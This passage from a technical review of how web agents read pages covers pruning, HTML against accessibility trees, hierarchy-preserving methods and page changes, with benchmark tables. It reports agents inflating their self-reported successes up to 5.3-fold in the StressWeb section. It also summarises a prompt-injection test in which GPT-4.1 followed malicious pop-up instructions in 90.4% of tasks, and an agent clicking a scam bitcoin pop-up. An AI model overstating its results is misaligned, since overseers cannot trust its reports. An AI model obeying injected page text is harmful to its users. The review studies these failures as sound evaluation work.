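These are different steps from the 1,101 in the first test, so the sub-tasks may not account for the whole drop from 88%. Zhang and colleagues also added their filter and grounder to UI-TARS, an agent that already worked well from screenshots. The share of steps it got entirely right rose only from 53.6% to 54.9%. A later section covers the division between planning and grounding, and the evidence that shorter lists of candidates help.

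Zhang and colleagues also ran a small test on live websites. GPT-4o completed 42.1% of tasks whether the scoring program or the model itself chose the candidates. GPT-4o mini improved from 26.3% to 31.6%. They report using 30 tasks, but all their percentages match fractions of 19. If there were 19 tasks, GPT-4o mini completed only one more, six instead of five.

### When a second language model does the pruning

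*FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan et al., 2025) tested pruning on whole tasks in working websites. The software numbers each line of the accessibility tree, and a cheap language model returns the ranges of lines that seem relevant to the task. Code deletes the rest and notes how many lines it removed. The main model then chooses an action based on the shortened tree.

The table gives the share of tasks completed when GPT-4.1 mini did the pruning, which removed 50–63% of the text on average:

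| Main model | WorkArena, full tree | WorkArena, pruned | WebArena, full tree | WebArena, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.7% | 52.7% | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.6% | 51.5% | 36.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.0% | 33.9% | 22.0% | 22.0% |

Each figure has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so most of these differences could be chance. The clearest result came from pruning with a better model, GPT-5 mini, which raised Qwen3-235B's success on WorkArena to 38.2%. It also brought GPT-4.1 back to 53.2%, about the same as with the full tree, and cut the cost by about 30%. Most of Claude's failures occurred because the pruning model had removed lines Claude needed to determine the state of the page.

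Cruder pruning lowered GPT-4.1's success rate on WorkArena from 53.6% to 44.5% when the software cut the tree off after 5,000 tokens, and to 45.8% when a keyword search kept about half the text. Kerboua and colleagues suggest that keyword and similarity searches discard parts of the page that the agent needs but the task description doesn't include. LineRetriever, an earlier method, is based on the same idea, according to the survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026). It looks for lines that will matter for later actions as well as lines that resemble the goal.

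An experiment on prompt injection shows how pruning can cause a grounding error. The researchers added pop-ups containing malicious instructions to a WebArena site. Without pruning, GPT-4.1 followed the instructions in 90.4% of tasks. With pruning and a warning about attacks, it did so in 1.0%, but it completed only 2.0% of its real tasks, compared with 51.8% without an attack. The pruning model had removed the entire pop-up from the agent's view, including the close button, which contained the malicious text. The pop-up still blocked the page, and the agent had no way to close it.

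### The case for full HTML

*Read More, Think More*, the April 2026 study by Enomoto and colleagues, compared two ways of representing the same pages. Its agents attempted 330 WorkArena tasks, made up of 33 types with ten variations each. At each step, they read either the accessibility tree, at about 6,700 tokens, or HTML, at about 56,700. The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and setting, 11 of which are shown here:

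| Model and setting | Tree | HTML | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | +17.5 |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | +8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | +14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5% | 56.7% | +11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, small budget | 28.5% | 34.5% | +6.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 39.7% | 32.1% | −7.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 45.0% | 39.8% | −5.2 |
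| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | −18.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 20.0% | 18.2% | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2% | 3.6% | −14.6 |

With the tree, GPT-5.1 led gpt-oss-20b by only nine points at high effort. With HTML, it led by 46.

More thinking helped the stronger models use HTML. GPT-5.1's gain from HTML doubled between low and high effort, and Gemini's nearly doubled with the larger thinking budget. But extra effort raised the weaker gpt-oss-20b's score by 26 points with the tree and only nine with HTML, so its loss from using HTML instead of the tree grew.

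Enomoto and colleagues also checked whether the models simply did better with tagged text, since their HTML had tags and their tree used indentation. GPT-5.1 still did 13.3 points better with HTML when they wrote the tree with tags. Gemini's advantage from HTML shrank from 11.2 points to 2.7 when they wrote the HTML with indentation. Format therefore seems to explain much of Gemini's gain, but less of GPT-5.1's.

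The researchers counted grounding errors for five of the settings. With HTML, total errors fell for GPT-5.1 and Gemini and rose for gpt-oss-20b. "Not found" errors rose for Gemini with the small thinking budget, as they had for weaker models, but Gemini with the large budget mostly avoided this increase. Intercepted clicks fell for every model, and most of all for the stronger ones.

The HTML in this experiment included style information such as `z-index`, which sets the order in which elements stack on the screen. Enomoto and colleagues suggest that stronger models use this information to work out which elements overlap. On the order form, such a model would see from the backdrop's style, `position:fixed; inset:0`, that a click on "Empty basket" will fail. The researchers have not tested this idea by removing the styles and rerunning the agents.

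### Which tasks needed the HTML?

HTML helped with some types of task and not others. Enomoto and colleagues report each type's contribution to the overall change in score. Converted into numbers of tasks, the changes at high reasoning effort are:

| Type of task | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering a list | 60 | +29 | +3 |
| Sorting a list | 60 | +22 | −7 |
| Reading charts | 40 | +10 | +1 |
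| Ordering from a catalogue | 90 | +2 | −37 |
| Filling in a record | 50 | −6 | −18 |
| Searching a knowledge base | 10 | +1 | −4 |
| Navigating menus | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 330 | +58 | −62 |

Filtering and sorting lists account for 51 of GPT-5.1's 58 additional tasks. On records, which are mostly labelled fields, even GPT-5.1 did slightly better with the tree.

In tests by Kerboua and colleagues, the agent failed harder WorkArena tasks such as sorting and filtering no matter how much of the accessibility tree it received. The tree probably lacks something these tasks require, in which case showing more or less of it would not help.

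In their later study, Enomoto and colleagues found one such missing detail. An agent had to filter a list of incidents by choosing "assignment group" in a menu. When the researchers removed the `class` attribute of a different menu nearby from the HTML, the agent clicked a link reading "-choose field-" instead. The class name had apparently helped the agent work out which menu to use. An accessibility tree doesn't include class names, so an agent that reads the tree would not see it.

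To find the detail, they took steps from successful runs and asked which pieces of the page the agent had relied on. A piece could be an element's text, its tag or a single attribute. They deleted those pieces and let the agent continue. If it failed twice, they narrowed the deleted set until restoring any one piece prevented that failure. The smallest sets averaged about two pieces on WorkArena, and 80% contained only one.

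The essential parts of a page were often outside its visible text. In the WorkArena cases, which use business software, deleting all visible text would have removed something essential 30.5% of the time. Deleting only the `value` attributes would have done so 22.0% of the time, compared with 16.9% for `id` and 10.2% for `class`. Visible text mattered much more on WebLinx, a set of recorded steps from ordinary websites, where deleting it would have removed something essential in 59.5% of cases. A pruning method that works on ordinary websites may therefore fail on business software.

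Keyword search can also miss elements the agent needs. In one case, an agent creating a user account had to set the date format to "dd/MM/yyyy", which shares no words with the task description. The search missed this option even when it kept 500 elements, but a rule that keeps every menu and menu option retained it.

### How the two results fit together

Pruning makes an agent's choice easier by removing distractors, but it sometimes removes the target or a clue to it. Removing distractors helped a lot in Prune4Web because the baseline was a small model that chose correctly less than half the time from full HTML. GPT-5.1 had much less trouble with long pages, so missing information could hurt its accuracy more.

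Pruning can improve accuracy only if the filter keeps the target element more often than the model would pick it from the full page. As a rough example, suppose a model picks the right element from a full page 95% of the time. If a filter keeps the target only 85.6% of the time, as GPT-4o's keywords did, the pruned agent can be right at most 85.6% of the time. Over the five steps of the order form, that filter would keep the target every time in about 46% of runs (0.856⁵), compared with about 89% for the trained 0.5B model, which kept the target 97.6% of the time. A real agent might recover from a failure by rewording its sub-task.

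Prune4Web shortened the HTML but kept details such as `class` and `id` available to its scoring function, while the comparison of HTML and trees changed the length, format and information at once. GPT-5.1's gain with HTML therefore does not show that long pages are harmless, because a shorter HTML page that kept the useful styles might have done even better.

Enomoto and colleagues also treated proprietary models as more capable and open-source models as less capable. This grouping is imperfect, because o3-mini is proprietary and did worse with HTML. All their tasks ran on a single platform, ServiceNow, so the results may not hold for other websites.

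HTML uses more than eight times as many tokens, even where it gives better results. In response to the finding, Kerboua and colleagues argue that pruning still makes sense when the main concern is cost or prompt injection, or when the model is weak.

### Tests with newer models

The later study by Enomoto and colleagues, from May 2026, compared 11 ways of handling HTML with two newer open models, including Qwen3.5-122B. Each method had to work on the same 33 WorkArena tasks, which the agents attempted twice. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-122B:

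| What the agent read | Share of the HTML kept | Tasks completed | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HTML | 100% | 48.5% | 66 s |
| Output of an optimised pruning program | 18% | 40.9% | 30 s |
| Only elements that are in the accessibility tree | 50% | 36.4% | 35 s |
| FocusAgent's selection of 50 elements | 22% | 31.8% | 211 s |
| Prune4Web's selection of 10 elements | 10% | 24.2% | 80 s |

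FocusAgent and Prune4Web were both slower than reading the full page because a large model had to run before the agent could act. Their times are averages over lists of 10 to 200 elements.

An open model did best with full HTML here, which suggests that a model's capability matters more than whether it is open. But with only 33 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the top score runs from 32% to 65%, and its lead over the optimised program could be chance. The comparison also used adapted versions of Prune4Web and FocusAgent. The Prune4Web version used a large model without special training and kept 10 elements instead of the default 20, so its 24.2% score does not directly contradict Zhang and colleagues' results.

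A language model produced the optimised program by repeatedly rewriting the pruning code, in a search that rewarded versions that kept the critical pieces while cutting the page to a fifth of its length. The best version for WorkArena keeps every button, link, field, label and menu option, and removes most other elements unless they share words with the task or the agent's past actions. It also deletes `class` attributes, which is why it failed on the incident list. The methods were much closer on the 300 WebLinx steps, where full HTML scored 14.4%, the optimised program 12.7% and Prune4Web 12.2%.

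No one seems to have repeated the comparison of HTML and accessibility trees with frontier models released since GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The nearest evidence comes from *EngiWorld* (2026), which tests agents on desktop engineering software. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29.8 on 100 tasks with screenshots alone and 29.1 with an accessibility tree added. The tree helped Kimi K3 and hurt Gemini 3.7 Flash. The test did not include web pages or any equivalent of HTML.

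Small differences in these tests could be due to chance. Wei and colleagues ran the same agent twice on the same 224 tasks, with random sampling turned off, and 12–14% of the outcomes changed. They estimate that a single rerun is unlikely to produce a gap of about four points or more. GPT-5.1's 17.5-point gain is well above that, but several of the differences in the FocusAgent results are not.

Enomoto and colleagues recommend matching the page representation to the model and the type of task. Wei and colleagues found this difficult to automate. They tested six representations, none of them raw HTML, with three models. On a classified-ads site, a screenshot with numbered marks did best by 8 to 10 points for some models, whereas text alone did best by about five points on a set of forum tasks. They then tried five ways of choosing a representation or a level of spending for each task, and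 none reliably beat using one well-chosen representation for every task. A program that makes this choice has to learn from successful runs, and weak agents produce few.

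## Does keeping the page's hierarchy reduce errors?

Keeping related elements grouped seems to help agents a little, but few experiments test the grouping by itself. Methods that preserve groups usually also shorten the page, add summaries or change how the agent names its target, and any of these could explain a better score.

### What flattening removes

Flattening a page means removing its containers and leaving their contents in one list. BrowserGym does some of this by default. According to Kwon and Lee, it deletes containers from the accessibility tree if they have no name or other properties, so elements that the developer had grouped become siblings.

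On the order form, the "Discount" and "Delivery" groups survive because they have names. Suppose the developer had used plain `<div>` containers instead, and had written each button before its field:

```html
<div>
  <button>Apply</button>
  <input aria-label="Discount code">
</div>
<div>
  <button>Apply</button>
  <select aria-label="Delivery speed">...</select>
</div>
```

After flattening, the agent would read this:

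```
dialog "Order form"
   a4  button "Apply"
   a3  textbox "Discount code"
   a7  button "Apply"
   a5  combobox "Delivery speed"
   a8  button "Place order" disabled
```

The order of the lines is now the only clue to which button does what. An agent that assumes each button belongs to the field above it would click `a7` to apply the discount code, which is a wrong-instance error. Kwon and Lee changed BrowserGym's rule to prevent this. Their version keeps an unnamed container if at least two of its branches hold something visible:

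```
dialog "Order form"
   generic
      a4  button "Apply"
      a3  textbox "Discount code"
   generic
      a7  button "Apply"
      a5  combobox "Delivery speed"
   a8  button "Place order" disabled
```

Other filters can have the same effect. The software that Yin and colleagues used drops every node that is hidden, covered or without a reference. That would help by removing "Empty basket" from the order form, but it would also remove a group label that has no reference of its own.

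Some nesting isn't worth keeping, though. *From User Interface to Agent Interface* (2025) describes an Android search screen that looks simple but has a complicated tree, because developers nest elements for modularity and speed. The extra layers don't help a model, but a program that removes them without constraints may also delete meaningful nodes.

The way the text shows nesting can also matter. In the WorkArena comparison by Enomoto and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b completed 27.6% of tasks when the HTML had tags and 14.8% when it had only indentation. With the much shorter accessibility tree, the same change made little difference (48.2% and 46.4%).

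### How D2Snap merges levels

D2Snap shortens a page by merging levels of its tree. Schiepanski and Piël (2025), in *Beyond Pixels*, introduced the method and revised their results in August 2026. It has three settings, each between 0 and 1:

- **Element merging (*r*)** sets the share of levels to remove. When D2Snap removes a container, it moves the contents up to the level above.
- **Attribute removal** sets a minimum score. D2Snap deletes every attribute that scores lower.
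- **Text removal** sets the share of sentences to cut from each piece of text. D2Snap cuts the least central sentences first and always leaves at least one.

To spread the removed levels evenly, D2Snap deletes a container at depth *d* (below the top level) if

*⌊d · r⌋ > ⌊(d − 1) · r⌋*

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. At *r* = 0.5, this removes levels 2, 4, 6 and so on. At *r* = 0.9, it removes levels 2 to 10 and keeps level 11.

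D2Snap never merges elements that a user can operate, such as buttons and links. It turns headings and other formatting into Markdown, a light text format in which `#` marks a heading. Schiepanski and Piël demonstrate this on a pizza menu, shown here without its attributes and descriptions:

```html
<section>
  <div>
    <h1>Our Pizza</h1>
    <div> <h2>Margherita</h2> ... <button>Add</button> </div>
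    <div> <h2>Capricciosa</h2> ... <button>Add</button> </div>
  </div>
</section>
```

With *r* = 0.9, the menu becomes:

```html
<section>
  # Our Pizza
  ## Margherita
  ...
  <button>Add</button>
  ## Capricciosa
  ...
  <button>Add</button>
</section>
```

The two "Add" buttons are now siblings, and the agent has to match each one to the heading above it. One of the most successful settings in D2Snap produces this structure, so D2Snap's results are weak evidence for preserving hierarchy.

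GPT-4o scored the attributes, giving `href` (a link's address) 0.91, `class` 0.77, `id` 0.68, `disabled` 0.34, `hidden` 0.28 and `style` 0.10. With a threshold of 0.3, D2Snap would delete the style that hides the locker number field on the order form, so the field would look usable. Schiepanski and Piël suggest removing hidden elements before running D2Snap, which would avoid this error.

### Why the Markdown version did worse

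Schiepanski and Piël tested the method on 52 page states. They drew 18 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, had a person complete each one, and saved the page before every action. Two software engineers then marked the elements that would move each task forward.

GPT-4o received one page state at a time and listed the elements to use. An answer counted as correct if it included a complete set of the marked elements, so the score resembles element accuracy more than task success. These are some of the results:

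| What GPT-4o received | Element merging | Attribute removal | Text removal | Correct, out of 52 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot with numbered boxes, plus a list of the elements | – | – | – | 35 (67%) | 3,780 |
| The numbered list alone | – | – | – | 32 (62%) | 1,460 |
| Full HTML | – | – | – | 22 (42%) | 139,780 |
| D2Snap | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 37 (71%) | 26,070 |
| D2Snap, reference settings | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 38 (73%) | 21,130 |
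| D2Snap | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 35 (67%) | 12,220 |
| D2Snap | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 29 (56%) | 11,760 |
| D2Snap, Markdown version | 1 | 1 | 0 | 24 (46%) | 5,240 |

The reference settings got only three more page states right than the marked screenshots. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −13.6 to +26.0 points, so either could be better. Schiepanski and Piël also chose the reference settings after seeing the results, which makes the 73% slightly optimistic.

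Full HTML did badly mainly because 22 of the 52 pages were too long for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o failed on all of those, it got 22 of the other 30 right, which is also 73%. The 30 pages were shorter and probably easier, but the match suggests that D2Snap helped mostly by making pages fit.

The Markdown version scored 27 points below the reference settings, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.002). Schiepanski and Piël conclude that agents need some of the HTML. But the Markdown version removed all attributes as well as all nesting, so either change could explain the gap.

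Losing the attributes also made targets harder to name. GPT-4o had to identify each element with a CSS selector, a short expression that matches elements by tag, attributes or position. On the order form, it could normally use the discount field's `id` and write `#code`. Without attributes, it would have to count the fields and write something like `input:nth-of-type(1)`.

Two results suggest that attributes explain much of the gap. Raising element merging from 0.3 to 0.9, with the other settings kept at 0.3, increased the number of correct answers from 37 to 38. The numbered list, which is completely flat, scored 62%. It lets the model name a target by number, so flatness seems much less of a problem when targets are easy to name.

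Hierarchy may matter more once attributes are removed. With attribute removal at 0.9, raising element merging from 0.3 to 0.6 reduced correct answers from 35 to 29 out of 52 page states, though this difference could be chance. A better test would remove all the nesting and keep the attributes, but none of the published settings does this. Models newer than GPT-4o may also cope better with losing either the hierarchy or the attributes.

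### Consecutive actions are close together

Kwon and Lee took a different approach, based on where people act on a page. In Mind2Web's recorded tasks, they found 12,009 pairs of consecutive actions on the same page. For each pair, they found the innermost container that holds both targets and calculated

*ratio = depth of the shared container / depth of the deepest element on the page*

A higher ratio means the two targets are in a smaller part of the tree. On the order form, if the frame's `<body>` is level 0, the deepest element is at level 5. The discount field and its "Apply" button share the "Discount" group at level 3, so their ratio is 0.6. That button and the delivery menu share only the dialog at level 2, so their ratio is 0.4. "Empty basket" and either "Apply" button share only the body, so their ratio is 0.

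The median ratio was 0.48 for real pairs of actions and 0.22 for the random baseline, and 81.7% of real pairs were above the baseline's median. An agent will therefore often need the same part of a page for its next action. The page also changed little between actions, with 52.9% of steps adding or removing no elements.

These findings support showing the agent a few branches of the tree in full, but a branch is not always a useful unit. *Contextual Associations Between Webpage Elements for Web Accessibility* (2026) cites an older result that elements with the same parent may be unrelated in meaning. Kwon and Lee give the example of a grid of cards, which an agent should treat as separate regions if each card shows a different product, but as one region if the cards together display reviews. The markup may look the same in both cases.

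### Region4Web and PageDigest

Region4Web divides the accessibility tree into such regions, and PageDigest decides which of them the agent sees in full. Together they work in five steps:

1. A small neural network works from the innermost elements outward. For each child of a container, it decides whether to merge the child into the container's region or cut it off as a region of its own. It considers features such as the container's role, depth and size, and compares the child with its siblings.
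2. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters writes a purpose for each region ("search form") and a summary of its current state.
3. The agent's main model reads these descriptions, the task and the earlier actions, and selects the relevant regions.
4. The agent sees the selected regions in full and only the purpose of the others.
5. Until the page's address changes, the software updates this digest with any changes to the page. If the digest leaves out something important, the agent can ask to see every region.

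After the discount step on the order form, the digest might look like this:

```
[Basket controls]
[Discount code form]
[Delivery speed form]
   a5  combobox "Delivery speed" value="Standard"
   a7  button "Apply"
[Order submission]
   a8  button "Place order" disabled
```

The agent no longer sees the discount "Apply" button, so it cannot click it by mistake. Keyword pruning, by contrast, gave both buttons the same score in the Prune4Web example.

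The network learned where to divide a page by training on labels that GPT-5 mini produced for about 22,000 real pages. GPT-5 mini then checked these labels, and Kwon and Lee kept only the pages on which it found no faulty region, about 9%. On held-out pages from that set, about 77% of the predicted regions overlapped well with the labelled ones. Kwon and Lee attribute most of the discarded pages to noise on real websites, so the method's accuracy is unknown on messy pages, where an agent most needs help.

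### Results on WebArena

Kwon and Lee ran four models on WebArena's 812 tasks with and without PageDigest. These are the success rates on each site, in percent:

| Model | Shop | Shop admin | Forum | GitLab | Map | Overall | Change in observation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0 → 41.1 | 57.1 → 54.5 | 65.1 → 60.5 | 46.1 → 50.5 | 24.8 → 28.4 | 45.2 → 47.5 | −30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.3 → 34.9 | 41.2 → 44.5 | 54.0 → 59.3 | 44.7 → 42.6 | 22.9 → 28.4 | 39.4 → 41.6 | −52% |
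| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.7 → 33.3 | 51.1 → 53.7 | 58.5 → 61.1 | 40.4 → 46.5 | 21.1 → 21.1 | 40.4 → 43.4 | −37% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.9 → 38.6 | 53.8 → 46.2 | 58.8 → 60.4 | 35.3 → 35.2 | 22.9 → 18.9 | 38.2 → 39.9 | −54% |

The clearest benefit is shorter observations. Success rose by only 2.3 points on average, and Kwon and Lee give no confidence intervals. If about 13% of outcomes flipped at random between runs, as in the reruns by Wei and colleagues, the success rates of two identical runs would typically differ by about 1.3 points (√(0.13/812) ≈ 0.013). Chance could therefore explain any one model's gain, but a small real benefit is likely because all four models improved.

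The results for single sites are much less certain because each site covers only some of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did worse on the shop's admin pages and the forum, Gemini on GitLab, and Qwen on the admin pages and the map. Qwen's overall gain came almost entirely from the shop, where its success rate rose by 15.7 points.

One of Kwon and Lee's examples shows how dividing a page could cause errors on the forum. Region4Web split a discussion page of 4,151 nodes into 345 regions. One region contained only an "Upvote" button, a "Downvote" button and the number 367, and its description did not include what the votes were for. An agent that had to vote on a particular comment could not tell from such descriptions which region to open. This might explain GPT-5.1's lower score on the forum, but the other three models did better there with PageDigest.

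Kwon and Lee also added PageDigest to two existing GPT-4o agents, replacing one agent's own method of shortening the page. SteP's success rate fell from 39.5% to 38.7% and AgentOccam's rose from 40.6% to 41.3%, so both were essentially unchanged.

Another experiment comes closer to testing the regions themselves. It used GPT-5.1 and a subset of 165 WebArena tasks:

| What GPT-5.1 read | Tasks completed | Average tokens |
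|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 48.5% | 5,410 |
| Whole page, divided into described regions | 50.3% | 5,922 |
| Model's own selection of elements, without regions | 46.1% | 4,013 |
| PageDigest | 53.9% | 3,814 |

Dividing the page into regions without hiding any of them gained three tasks out of 165, which is too few to mean much. PageDigest completed 13 more tasks than the version that selected elements, at about the same length. This is the best evidence that an agent should choose whole branches of the tree instead of single elements. However, the two versions also differ in how the model selects, and PageDigest's gain over the plain tree was 5.4 points on this subset but only 2.3 on the full set.

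Kwon and Lee examined 50 failed PageDigest runs. They found badly drawn regions in 2% of the runs and misleading descriptions in another 2%. In 10%, the model failed to select a region it needed.

### Other methods that use the tree

*WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) divides the page with fixed rules instead of a trained network. It splits the DOM into smaller and smaller branches, stopping when a branch is small enough or has a tag that marks a group, such as a form, list or table. A language model writes a one-sentence summary of each section. The agent chooses sections from these summaries, extracts the relevant details from each separately, and condenses them into a paragraph before it acts.

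With GLM-4-32B, an open model, the full system completed 58.8% of the same kind of 165-task subset, compared with 41.2% when the researchers replaced the reading process with a single prompt containing the whole accessibility tree. But this change also reduced the agent's history from summaries of earlier pages to a list of actions, so hierarchy may explain only part of the loss. The full system's prompts were much shorter, averaging 1,850 tokens instead of 8,793. However, it needed so many more of them that it used 47 million tokens in total, compared with 36 million for the single-prompt version.

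Hwang and colleagues' agent completed 68.7% of the tasks with GPT-5, more than PageDigest did with GPT-5.1. This does not show that fixed rules divide pages better, because their software had explored every website before the test and could fill in a form or search a site as one action.

In *A11y-Compressor*, Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026) present a method for desktop software that handles layers as well as groups. They note that a linearized accessibility tree, which is written out as one sequence of elements, lists a dialog alongside the background elements it blocks. Their software treats elements that have just appeared on an otherwise unchanged screen as a possible dialog, and also looks for words such as "cookie" and "accept". It then lists the dialog separately, removes repeated text and sorts the remaining elements into regions by screen position.

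On 358 desktop tasks, the method raised Qwen3-VL-32B's success rate from 15.6% to 20.7% and reduced the input to 22% of its original length. On the 44 tasks in the web-browsing category, the model completed 11 instead of 8. Each part of the method did less well alone:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original linearized tree | 15.6% |
| Removing repetition only | 15.6% |
| Separating dialogs only | 13.4% |
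| Sorting into regions only | 13.4% |
| All three | 20.7% |

Sorting elements into regions therefore did not help by itself. In one task, a privacy dialog covered a flight booking page, much as the backdrop covers "Empty basket" on the order form. The agent tried to use the controls behind the dialog when it was given the linearized tree, but with the full method it changed and confirmed the privacy settings, then finished the task. Takeshita and colleagues found that separating the dialog was enough to get an agent past it, but the agent then often failed at a later step.

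## What happens when a page's structure changes?

An agent acts on the page as it stood at the last reading. If the page has changed since then, a correct reading can still lead to an error. Suppose that applying the discount code reloads the order form and adds a "Remove discount" button, and that the agent's software then numbers the elements again from the top. Every reference after the first "Apply" button moves on by one. An agent that planned all five actions from its first reading still has three to send:

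| Planned action | What the reference now names | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `select_option('a5', 'Express')` | "Remove discount" button | Grounding error: wrong type |
| `click('a7')` | Hidden locker field | Grounding error: hidden |
| `click('a8')` | The delivery "Apply" button | Accepted, and applies standard delivery |

The last action does the most harm, because the browser reports a successful click and the agent may conclude that it has placed the order.

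An agent that rereads the form before each action sees the new references and avoids all three errors. The risk is mainly to agents that send several actions after one reading, including those that save successful sequences as short programs, or skills. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* explains that a skill's first action may reload the page, and its later references can then point to different elements or to nothing. Gemini 3 Flash completed 41.0% of 655 WebArena tasks with such skills and 41.4% without them, given ten steps in both cases. Stale references are one likely reason the skills didn't help.

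Other methods of identifying a target fail in different ways. The selector `#code` stops matching if a developer renames the discount field's `id`. If a cookie banner opens over a button, Playwright reports an intercepted click, while an agent that clicks at coordinates clicks the banner. A button that loads after the agent observes the page is missing from that observation.

### Changes between reading and acting

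Even an agent that rereads the page at every step leaves a gap, because the model needs time to choose an action. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, put this at 5 to 15 seconds per step. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement can load during the gap and cover the spot that the agent is about to click. The general condition for this kind of error is

*Bind(a, s_read) ≠ Bind(a, s_act)*

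where *Bind(a, s)* is the element or value that action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. The agent sends the same action it planned, but the action now has a different target.

One study tested ten open-source agents on nine pages that changed on a fixed schedule and on five real websites that change on their own. Seven of the agents clicked at coordinates, and they hit the wrong target every time a pop-up, a rotating carousel or a late advertisement moved the layout. The other three named the element they wanted to click and never hit the wrong target. They clicked the element if it was still there, and if it was gone, the action usually failed with an error.

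The way an agent clicks mattered more here than the page information it receives. Midscene, one of the seven agents, receives a structured description of the page but acts by coordinates, and it did as badly as the agents that used only screenshots.

Naming an element did not help when the layout stayed the same but the content changed. In one test, an agent had to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was deciding. All ten agents failed every test of this kind, and every test in which a one-time password or a CAPTCHA expired. The researchers timed the changes to occur during that delay and chose real sites known to change, so the results do not measure how often this happens in ordinary browsing.

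One remedy is to check for changes just before the action. Two standard browser tools, `MutationObserver` and `ResizeObserver`, record edits to the DOM and changes in element size while the model computes its next action. If either records a change, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. In one agent, the error occurred in 100% of cases without the check and 0% with it, over ten runs of each case. A warning in the prompt made no difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action.

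Cancelling an action does not complete the task, though, and many pages change constantly for harmless reasons. An advertisement that refreshes every few seconds could stop the agent repeatedly. The observers also cover only shadow DOMs and same-origin frames, so they would miss a change inside an order form loaded from a payment company's domain.

Late loading can also cause errors when an agent reads a page before it has finished loading. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a proxy between GPT-4o agents and three existing benchmarks, and delayed the scripts that make buttons appear and work. Delays of more than 5 seconds clearly lowered success for the agents that used Playwright, but an agent built on Selenium coped with delays of up to 30 seconds.

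When the proxy returned error pages instead, many agents gave up. On WebArena, success fell from 12.4% to 3.7% with network errors and to 5.3% with server errors, and the average run shortened from 12.6 steps to about three. A prompt telling the agent to refresh the page raised success to 7.1% and 9.0%, respectively. These figures come from an old model with a low starting score, and a page that fails to load is not a structural problem. But pages also fail to load on real sites, and an overall success rate does not show whether an agent failed for that reason or because it misread a page.

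### Noisy markup and altered behaviour

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of different kinds of change. The researchers generated ten websites, including a shop, an email system and a calendar, and wrote 149 tasks for them. Eight models attempted each task once on the clean site and once with each of six changes, with the same instructions every time.

The agents received the page's HTML, the current screenshot and the two before it. They named a target with a selector, such as a button's text, and could fall back on coordinates. A script checked the page after each action against a list of milestones, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field. The scores below are the percentage of these checkpoints that the agents passed, which is not the same as task success rate:

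| Setting | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean site | 55.5 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Noisy DOM | 49.6 | 51.5 | 49.8 |
| Text resized, elements rotated or moved | 49.1 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| Clicks and typing fail at random (35%) | 45.5 | 47.7 | 46.1 |
| Pop-ups interrupt the task | 39.8 | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 29.0 | 39.0 | 31.3 |
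| Some buttons need a double click, with no notice | 23.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 |

Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in all seven settings. They needed an average of 7 steps on the clean sites and at most 10.3 on the altered ones. GPT-5.2 used 66 steps on the clean sites and 96 when buttons needed an unannounced double click.

The noisy DOM contained split text, hidden or decoy elements, altered attributes and lightly encoded content. On the order form, a button might look like this:

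```html
<button class="q7x">
  <span>Ap</span><span style="display:none">zz</span><span>ply</span>
</button>
```

The user still sees "Apply", but a selector that searches for that word may find nothing.

This noise lowered GPT-5.2's score by about six points and Claude Opus 4.5's by about 3.5. One such drop could be chance, but all eight models lost between 2.1 and 5.9 points, so the effect is probably real. The agents already missed an average of 46% of checkpoints without the noise, which raised that share only to 50%. They could check the markup against screenshots, so an agent that reads only text might lose more. Bai and colleagues did not vary how deeply the elements were nested.

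Pop-ups reduced performance nearly three times as much as noisy markup did, and an unannounced double-click requirement reduced it about seven times as much. In the double-click setting, the HTML and screenshot are accurate but do not show that the button now needs a double click. The agent has to notice that its click only selected the button and then try something else, which most did not do. In 96% of runs, the agent repeated the same action consecutively at least once, compared with 58% on the clean sites, and one agent sent the same action 92 times. Agents also reported up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

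Few real websites require a double click, so the size of that loss is better evidence of how poorly these agents adapt than of how often they would fail in practice. The pop-up result is closer to everyday browsing, but it varies with the type of pop-up. Kara and colleagues found that agents usually handled harmless pop-ups with a close button correctly. When a pop-up offered free bitcoin and led to another website, GPT-4o clicked it in 109 of 112 tasks.

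### When saved selectors stop matching

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, tested a narrower change that leaves the page looking the same. They shuffled the `id`, `class` and `data-*` attributes each time a WebArena page loaded. They compared three agents that reuse skills, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and also tested them with a random delay of up to three seconds before each action and again a week later:

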